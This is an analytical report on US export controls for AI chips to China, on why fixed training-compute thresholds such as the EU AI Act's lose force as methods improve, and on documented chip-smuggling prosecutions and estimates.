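The rule still doesn't cover very small chips. Dividing an H100 into ten would give chips with a TPP of 1,583 each, which is too low for the rule to apply however dense they are, but the buyer would have to connect ten times as many, at considerable expense. The rule also exempts chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as graphics cards for games, as long as their TPP is below 4,800.

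Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, falls just under the limits in the table. It uses the same silicon as the H100, with most of the arithmetic units disabled. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, below the 2,400 threshold. Its density is 2,368 / 814 = 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. None of the four rows applies, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence or even a notification.

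Some of this rewriting happened because BIS acted quickly, putting the 2022 limits into force before asking for public comments. When companies complained, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. That is a reasonable defence, but acting without that delay meant that chip designers were looking for gaps in the rule before outside engineers had the chance to criticise it in public.

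### Memory bandwidth and the H20

The H20 was much less of a step down than its TPP suggests. Because BIS had dropped the transfer test, Nvidia could give the chip the full 900 GB/s links that the H800 had lacked. Nvidia also gave it faster memory than the H100's, since none of the limits on the chip covered memory.

How fast a chip can run a language model depends heavily on its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it reads data from memory. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each token. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 70 GB. The H100 reads about 3,300 GB/s, so for a single user it can produce at most 3,300 / 70, or about 47 tokens per second. The H20 reads about 4,000 GB/s and can produce up to 57, while using less than 3 per cent of its arithmetic capacity.

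The H100 pulls ahead when a data centre answers many users together, because one reading of the weights serves all of them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Long inputs and outputs have the opposite effect, and *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) identifies them as the work for which memory bandwidth matters most. They became common from late 2024, with models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

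On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to a filing by Nvidia, the requirement also covered, regardless of TPP, any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the transfer rate between chips) or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, in a quarter when it sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s (Nvidia, 2025).

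The government reversed course in July 2025 and said it would grant the licences, although the H20 had not changed since April. Blablová and Rahman note that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had personally lobbied President Trump, and Fortune (2025) links the decision to a truce in the trade war with China.

| Chip | TPP | Transfer between chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | When sales to China first needed a licence |
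| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 1,500–2,000 | August 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 1,500–2,000 | October 2023 rule |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,300 | August 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,300 | October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | From its launch |

### The government changes its mind about the H200

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China, and that AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, could sell its MI325X there. JD Supra reports that the US government would take a 25 per cent fee in return.

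BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of refusal with a case-by-case review of licence applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It did not change the definition of a restricted chip, so an H200 still needs a licence.

BIS based these two limits on products already on the market. They sit just above the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. In 2022 and 2023, BIS had chosen the limits first and Nvidia had then designed chips to fit them. This time BIS also accepted only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. This condition, which has no equivalent in the earlier rules, makes it pointless to design another H20.

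Applicants must meet several other conditions. Exports of a given chip to China, measured by TPP, may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must show that American buyers won't have to wait longer and that the chips are not for military use. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims.

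Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the rule in a press release, saying that controls should change as technology does and that these sales would strengthen the American technology industry. The first argument has some merit, because Nvidia had faster products by then and the H200 was no longer its best chip. Officials had used similar reasoning when they raised the computer limits in the 1990s. But the H200 had not become much more outdated since the summer of 2025, when the government was still debating whether China should get the far weaker H20. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) describes a hearing at which lawmakers and witnesses disputed the idea that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, and warned that better chips would help it do so.

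On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing data that the government normally keeps confidential. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that companies asked to ship 3.4 million advanced chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved about 26 per cent of them, or 879,868 chips according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military.

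Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that about ten companies had permission by May 2026 but none had received any chips. In July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very small, which Legis1 calls the first official confirmation of any deliveries. The published records list several large approved orders as not shipped, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China. The approvals are therefore much better evidence of American policy than of how much computing power China gained.

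The reasons for the small deliveries are unclear. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, thought China was "rejecting" the H200. The fee, the testing and the other American conditions may also have put buyers off.

### Can Huawei replace Nvidia?

The most common objection to the limits is that they create the competitor they are meant to hold back. According to Fortune, Nvidia has complained that controls encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market. A member of Congress passed on the same warning from a constituent when BIS asked for comments on the 2022 rule. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips was about 90 per cent before the controls, and Huang said in May 2025 that it had fallen to 50 per cent.

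China would probably have replaced some American chips with its own even without export controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* points out that Chinese policy already aims at technological self-reliance, and that China restricts foreign companies' access to its market as its own companies become more capable. If so, selling China more American chips would at most delay the substitution. It would also fill gaps in what China can make for itself, which is the main argument for restricting sales.

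The specifications of Chinese chips have been catching up with those of Western chips. Blablová and Rahman, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the best Western chips were about ten times as fast as the best Chinese ones in 2018 but only three times as fast in 2025. The 2025 figure compares Huawei's Ascend 910C, which performs about 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with Nvidia's B200, which performs 2,250 trillion. The memory bandwidth of Chinese chips had grown by about 24 per cent a year since 2017, compared with 13 per cent for other chips.

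*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. Its December 2025 estimate was that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. The disagreement comes partly from McGuire's use of TPP, which takes a chip's best result at any bit length. Nvidia has recently improved most at very short bit lengths. Its B300 is only slightly faster than the B200 at 16 bits, but at 4 bits it performs about 15,000 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 60,000. That is five times the 12,032 of Huawei's 910C. Four-bit numbers are more useful for running models than for training them, so the gap in training is probably smaller than McGuire's figure implies.

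The two analyses agree about manufacturing, which is the more important constraint. Huawei designs its chips but depends on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to make them. Export controls on chipmaking machines have kept SMIC at the 7-nanometre generation of technology, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of SMIC's chips work, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures for Nvidia. According to Huawei's own plans, its new chips for 2026 would have a lower TPP than the 910C, and it would not have a chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027.

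Memory is a second bottleneck. AI chips need stacks of fast memory next to the processor, and the United States restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could have up to 1.5 million pieces of processor silicon in 2025 but only enough memory to finish 200,000 to 300,000 chips. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. None of these figures measures how much SMIC can make, because Huawei had also obtained two to three million pieces of silicon from TSMC in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls.

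McGuire handles this uncertainty by using two sets of assumptions, one in line with the highest public estimates for 2025 and one twice as high.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

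The forecasts for 2026 and 2027 assume that both companies follow their announced plans and that SMIC does not find a way past 7 nanometres. They also use TPP, which favours Nvidia for the reason already given. But correcting for this would change the result by about a factor of two, and even in the high case Nvidia produces fifty times as much computing power in 2027.

The licences of 2025 and 2026 look large compared with these forecasts. If all the approved chips had been H200s, their combined TPP would have been about 13.9 billion (879,868 × 15,832). A million Huawei chips, McGuire's median case for 2026, would total 12 billion even if every one were a 910C. BIS thus approved more computing power in six months than Huawei was likely to produce in a year. The difference in real performance would be wider, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that the 910C achieved only about 60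 per cent of the H100's performance.

Chinese developers also have reasons besides speed to prefer Nvidia. Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which has been refined for more than fifteen years. Developers describe Huawei's equivalent as unstable and poorly documented, and Huawei has had to send engineers to its largest customers to help them move their code. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90 per cent were trained on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for running models and save their Nvidia chips for training, so Huawei's chips will probably replace Nvidia's first in running models, the kind of work that the TPP limit measured worst.

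Much of the argument about substitution conflates two controls. A limit on chip exports gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, while a limit on chipmaking machines restricts how much Huawei can sell them. As long as Huawei can't fill the orders it already has, more demand will do little to raise its output in the short run. It does give Huawei and SMIC revenue and experienced customers, which would matter much more if SMIC obtained or learned to build better machines. The critics' argument that chip limits help Huawei is therefore stronger for the 2030s than for 2026.

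A 1995 Stanford study of computer exports argued that a limit should not be lower than the performance of the best machine a barred country can make for itself. Going by specifications alone, Huawei's 910C would put that level at a TPP of about 12,000, and the limit of 4,800 would be far too low. But the study's test was meant for machines that were useful one at a time. An AI developer needs tens of thousands of chips, so the number of 910Cs Huawei can deliver is what matters, and by McGuire's figures it can't deliver enough even for the Chinese market.

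## Why does a limit set in training compute lose its force?

Some rules apply to the finished model rather than to the chips a developer can buy. Several of these use training compute as a stand-in for capability, because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested what the model can do. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed limit gradually misses more of the models it was meant to cover.

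### Two rules that count operations

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk, based on other evidence such as benchmark results or the number of users.

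As the American counterpart, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created the classification 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. The count included fine-tuning but not collecting and curating training data. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and BIS would normally refuse unless the destination was one of 18 partners. But companies based in the United States or a partner country could move weights to most other places without a licence if they met security conditions. The framework put no new limits on using a model over the internet.

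4E091 exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, since nobody has much reason to steal a model when a better one is free to download. BIS expected powerful models to keep coming from foreign sources, which would make controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier ineffective.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework, as Morrison Foerster recounts. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the November 2026 rule's statement that the framework "has never been enforced". That rule removed both 4E091 and a companion provision for weights trained abroad using American technology, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Because 4E091 was never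 enforced, the case that technical progress would have weakened it rests on arithmetic and on what happened with other models.

### The arithmetic of erosion

If training methods become *g* times more efficient each year, a capability that needs *C* operations today will need *C*/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. Matching a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would, two years later, take 10<sup>26</sup>/9, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, if *g* = 3, and 10<sup>26</sup>/36, or about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, if *g* = 6. The table also includes a much faster rate, which one researcher thinks plausible.

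| Yearly improvement (*g*) | Operations needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until a tenth is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 25 months |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 15 months |
| 20 | 5.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 9 months |

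The last column also shows how long it takes for a capability that once needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to need only 10<sup>25</sup>, the European threshold.

Cheaper chips don't change the number of operations a model needs, but they let more developers afford them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Combined with *g* = 3, this means the cost of a given capability falls about 4.2-fold a year. The first model above 10<sup>25</sup> operations was GPT-4, in March 2023, and Epoch AI counted more than 30 by June 2025. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional, and misses newer ones that match the models it was written for.

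### Where the estimates come from

Anson Ho and colleagues made the standard estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected more than 200 results, from 2012 to 2023, on how accurately language models predict the next word in two standard collections of text. They fitted a formula linking prediction error to a model's size and the amount of its training data, with terms that let both count for more in later years. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, which makes *g* = 2<sup>12/8</sup>, or about 2.8. The margin of error on the halving time, 5 to 14 months, puts *g* between 1.8 and 5.3.

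Few people use a model only to predict the next word of a news article. In December 2025, Ho and a different group published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which places results from many tests on a single scale of capability. The paper estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year. Such tests also capture improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to reason through a problem, which the 2024 method largely missed.

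Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, got a much higher figure. He looked only at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on a capability index, he tracked the lowest compute any model had used to reach it and measured how fast that amount fell. It fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how he averaged the levels. He forecast a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance of its being between 2 and 200, and warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes.

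These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho's groups looked for the general trend across models, while Scher tracked the most efficient developers catching up with what others had already done. Catching up is easier because a follower knows the goal is reachable and can use published methods and the outputs of stronger models. Scher's measure is more relevant for judging a threshold, since a threshold has failed as soon as anyone gets the capability with less compute. It is also the least reliable, because it depends on a few record-setting models, outsiders' guesses about their compute, and test scores that some developers optimise for.

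There may be no single *g*. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested individual innovations on small models and could explain only a small part of the 22,000-fold improvement that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage grows with compute. If they are right, better methods have helped small developers less than large ones, and less than the formula implies.

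### DeepSeek-V3

A strong model can be trained with far less compute than the thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, whose weights it released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, so by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. This is about a third of the European threshold and 3 per cent of the American one. Meta's Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, over eleven times as much, yet V3 matched or beat it on most of the tests that DeepSeek published.

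The reported cost of training DeepSeek's V3 model made headlines. It was $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek notes that this covers only the final training and excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of the company's own chips. Dario Amodei, the head of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that V3 was roughly as good as American models seven to ten months older and that its cost was about what the existing trend predicted. That makes V3 less surprising, but the same trend of falling costs weakens fixed compute thresholds.

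Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) uses DeepSeek to argue that algorithmic efficiency has outpaced hardware controls, then recommends compute thresholds as one of several layers of control. That argument applies at least as strongly to the thresholds. A developer with efficient methods still has to obtain chips, but if its model falls below a threshold, the rule doesn't apply to it. DeepSeek's V3 model is also weak evidence that chips don't matter, since it was trained on Nvidia chips that were legal to sell to China until October 2023.

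The November 2026 rule on rented computing has a similar weakness, since it applies only above 12 million TPP in total, equal to about 758 H100s. WilmerHale calls this threshold notably low, at less than half of what the 2025 framework would have let companies export without a licence. Yet 758 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, could complete V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours of training in about five months.

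### Better methods also help the leaders

Cheaper training does not necessarily help small developers catch up. Pilz and colleagues describe a model's performance as depending on how many operations a developer's money buys and how much performance those operations produce. Both improve over time. Reaching a given performance therefore costs less, so more developers can do it, which they call the access effect. In one of their examples, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same spending also buys a better model, which they call the performance effect, and this benefits the biggest spenders too.

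Suppose one developer can use 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train a model and another can use 10<sup>26</sup>, with *g* = 3 for both. The smaller developer will match the larger one's present model in about 4.2 years, the time it takes for methods to improve a hundredfold. By then, the larger developer will be able to use its 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model that would take 10<sup>28</sup> today, so the smaller one will still be 4.2 years behind. In practice, the leaders also increase their spending and keep some of their methods secret, which widens the gap. The gap narrows when performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for software that reads handwritten digits, or when a leader publishes its weights.

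How much the erosion matters depends on what the threshold is for. New dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models of the developers that spend the most, and a threshold near the frontier will catch those models as long as someone keeps raising it. But if the aim is to keep a particular capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, away from everyone unauthorised, any fixed threshold will eventually fail because of the access effect. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the time before others catch up to prepare defences, for example by having the strongest models find software flaws before weaker ones can exploit them. They concede that this may not work in biology, where defence may be much harder than attack.

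### Compute that the threshold doesn't count

A training threshold also misses compute that somebody else spent, which a developer can benefit from through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. In its January 2025 report on R1, a model trained to reason at length, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a model with 32 billion weights made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Extensive trial-and-error training on problems brought the model to 47 per cent on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Fine-tuning the same starting model on some 800,000 examples prepared with R1 brought it to 72.6 per cent. The fine-tuned model's compute total does not include the operations that went into training R1.

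The AI Act's explanatory text does count compute spent on generating artificial training data, but producing a teacher's answers takes far less than training the teacher did. 4E091 left out data collection and curation, and it is unclear whether that covered data written by another model. (Hosted developers try to stop outsiders from distilling their models on a large scale, with mixed success.)

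A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer. In December 2024, ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a test of abstract puzzles, reported that OpenAI's newly announced o3 model scored 75.7 per cent in a low-compute setting and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing. The training compute was identical, so a training threshold would not distinguish between the two settings.

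Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere combined both methods in *s1* (2025). They started with another 32-billion-weight Alibaba model, for which Alibaba had already done nearly all the computation, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 worked answers from one of Google's models. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Even at full speed, those chips could have performed only about 2.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations in that time, or one 400,000th of the European threshold. Making the fine-tuned model think for longer then raised its AIME score from 50 to 57 per cent.

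Running a model at length for many users still takes a lot of chips, so hardware controls continue to partly limit this kind of capability after a training threshold no longer does.

### GPT-2

The longest record of a capability getting cheaper is for GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it first published only a version with 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

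By then others had built their own versions. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had reproduced the model and would publish it, but he changed his mind after discussing it with OpenAI and others. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a model of the same size, built with about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google. They argued that many others could do the same. The staged release had delayed people with a similar budget by about six months.

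Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, has since reproduced GPT-2 for far less than it originally cost to train, which he puts at about $43,000. In July 2024 he did it for $672, running eight H100s for 24 hours. In January 2026 he needed three hours and about $73, and later versions of his code cut that to about $48. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-2's original training took about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Karpathy's three-hour run can't have used more than 9 × 10<sup>19</sup>, so a threshold of 10<sup>21</sup>, set in 2019 to catch GPT-2, would have missed an equivalent model trained with less than a tenth of that compute.

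A fall from $43,000 to $73 in seven years is about 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. That is fast, but slower than the 4.2-fold a year estimated for algorithms and hardware together. At that rate, the cost would have fallen more than 20,000-fold. The gap fits Gundlach's finding that small models have gained less from better methods. The comparison is rough, though, because Karpathy matched GPT-2's average score on a set of tests, not its exact behaviour, and he was working on a public hobby project with no commercial reason to find the lowest possible cost.

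### How far behind are open-weight models?

Nobody needs to train a frontier model if they can download an equivalent one. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about four months on average. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, finds a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. American government evaluators judged China's DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, and in July they judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American model released about six months earlier, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

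If 4E091 had survived, it would have protected each closed model for roughly as long as these lags, because the exemption would have lifted the control once an open-weight model was as good. A few months of protection per model may still be worth having if the frontier keeps moving, since the control would always cover the newest models.

The lags run from one public release to another, so they leave out the time a company uses a model internally before selling it. They are also averages over tests, and the gap can be much larger on the hardest tasks. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot's Kimi K3 never fully succeeded at a hacking test on which the best closed models averaged 20 successes in 41 tasks. The lags don't measure algorithmic progress either, because an open-weight developer may catch up by using more compute. Finally, they may depend on open developers distilling the closed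 models they are trying to match, in which case blocking distillation would lengthen the lags.

Not everyone who downloads a model can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2,800 GB at one byte each. Holding them in memory requires at least 35 H100s with 80 GB each. But a model several months behind can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM 5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser.

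### A first filter that someone has to maintain

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is a good first filter, rather than a measure of danger. A developer knows the figure before training begins, can calculate it easily, and can't easily keep it low while building a frontier model. Crossing the threshold should lead to closer inspection, which should then determine which duties apply. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, replies in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for this to work. Heim and Koessler's argument is stronger for models at the frontier, where a false alarm results in some extra testing. Hooker's objection is strongest for models below the threshold, because the filter lets them through without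 inspection.

Both the EU and the United States expected to revise their thresholds. The AI Act empowers the Commission to amend its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. Over six months, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.7 if *g* = 3 and 2.4 if *g* = 6. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) said that the American control would "initially" apply at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The exemption for models weaker than the best open-weight one could raise the threshold automatically but not lower it, so a closed model trained efficiently enough to use fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have stayed outside the control however capable it was.

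To revise a threshold well, a regulator needs the legal power to change it, disclosure from developers of how much compute they used, including to generate data, and its own tests of what models just below the threshold can do. California's 2025 law on frontier models, which also uses 10<sup>26</sup> operations, requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

The regulator also has to choose whether to lower or raise the threshold. Suppose the EU wanted its threshold to keep covering the capability that 10<sup>25</sup> operations produced in December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the Act. By December 2026 it would have to lower the number to about 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> if *g* = 3, or 4.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> if *g* = 6. The Commission's guidelines treat 10<sup>23</sup> as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all, so at the faster rate every such model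 would fall under the Act's presumption of systemic risk. Raising the number would keep the list of regulated developers short, but it would leave out models with all the capabilities that the original rule was meant to cover.

California avoids part of this choice by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Better algorithms don't weaken a revenue test, but the test exempts a small company that publishes a dangerous model.

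## How do restricted chips reach buyers who are barred from them?

Some people evade the chip limits by buying restricted chips in a country where the sale is legal and diverting them to China. Even if everyone obeyed the rules, limits on chips and on training compute would still lose force over time.

Until November 2026, American companies could ship AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand without a licence, unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. In a typical diversion, a middleman orders servers from an American supplier and falsely names a customer in one of those countries as the end user. Once the servers arrive, a freight company takes them to Hong Kong or mainland China. The paperwork appears to be in order, so the supplier can detect the fraud only by checking whether the named customer exists, has a data centre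 and could use so many chips.

Once restricted chips reach China, little stops their sale. Dealers there can legally sell them, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and many advertise them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. Epoch AI thinks resale prices may be one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charges. Buyers pay this markup, and the middlemen make their living from it.

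### Charges and guilty pleas

On 8 December 2025, American prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, a smuggling case that involved Nvidia H200 chips, among other goods. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that President Trump said the same day that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers and received more than $50 million from China to fund the scheme. The court scheduled Hsu's sentencing for February 2026. Prosecutors have also charged Benlin Yuan and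 Fanyue Gong but have not yet proved their guilt. Gong's workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

The $160 million includes attempted shipments. Epoch AI, relying on the plea agreement, counts only 1,776 chips as having reached China. Those chips would be worth $44 million at about $25,000 each, the price implied by other cases in Epoch's database.

The largest case concerns servers made by Supermicro, a Californian company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the charges prosecutors brought in March 2026 against Yih-Shyan Liaw, the company's co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager at its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors allege that the three arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia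 that passed them on to China.

The $2.5 billion is the value of what that company bought. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege that about a fifth of this, $510 million worth of servers, reached China in April and May 2025. They also allege that the company couldn't have stored or used the quantities it ordered, and that brokers diverted "most" of the servers. If prosecutors are right, the value of the servers that reached China is probably well above $510 million.

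Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court has moved his trial to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant. The company said in August that an independent review had cleared its current senior managers of knowing about the scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

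| Case | Amount | Alleged transit countries | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million, including attempts | Several | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Yuan and Gong charged |
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion sold to the intermediary; $510 million explicitly alleged to have reached China | One or more in Southeast Asia | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |
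| Greg Lui, California | More than $300 million | Malaysia, Singapore | Charged September 2026, arrested October 2026 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s exported; two more shipments stopped | Malaysia, Thailand | Four people charged November 2025 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Orders for 750 and 500 servers, both of which failed | Thailand | Charged March 2026 |

Some of these schemes look easy to spot in hindsight. Despite its name, Janford Realtor never handled any property, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Its alleged orders included ten supercomputers, which law enforcement stopped before they left for China. In the Lui case, a packing list showed 27 servers going to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had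 gone to China, according to the indictment described in the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

A supplier's own checks can stop restricted chips from reaching barred buyers. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes how Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in the name of a buyer in Thailand. One company's compliance controls stopped that deal and a later attempt to buy 500 servers.

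Other countries also prosecute this trade. Singapore charged three people in 2025 in a server fraud case that its prosecutors valued at $390 million. Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300, a much newer chip than the H100, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

### How many chips get through?

CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In its simulation, which extrapolates from known cases, some smugglers use shell companies to buy small lots from resellers, while others set up real cloud companies abroad, order in bulk and send part of each order to China. The median estimate was that smuggled chips provided 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024,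 with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that the chips smuggled into China through the end of 2025 had as much computing capacity as 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's total AI computing capacity at the time. That figure is the median, and the 90 per cent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the upper end, smuggled chips would have supplied most of China's AI computing capacity.

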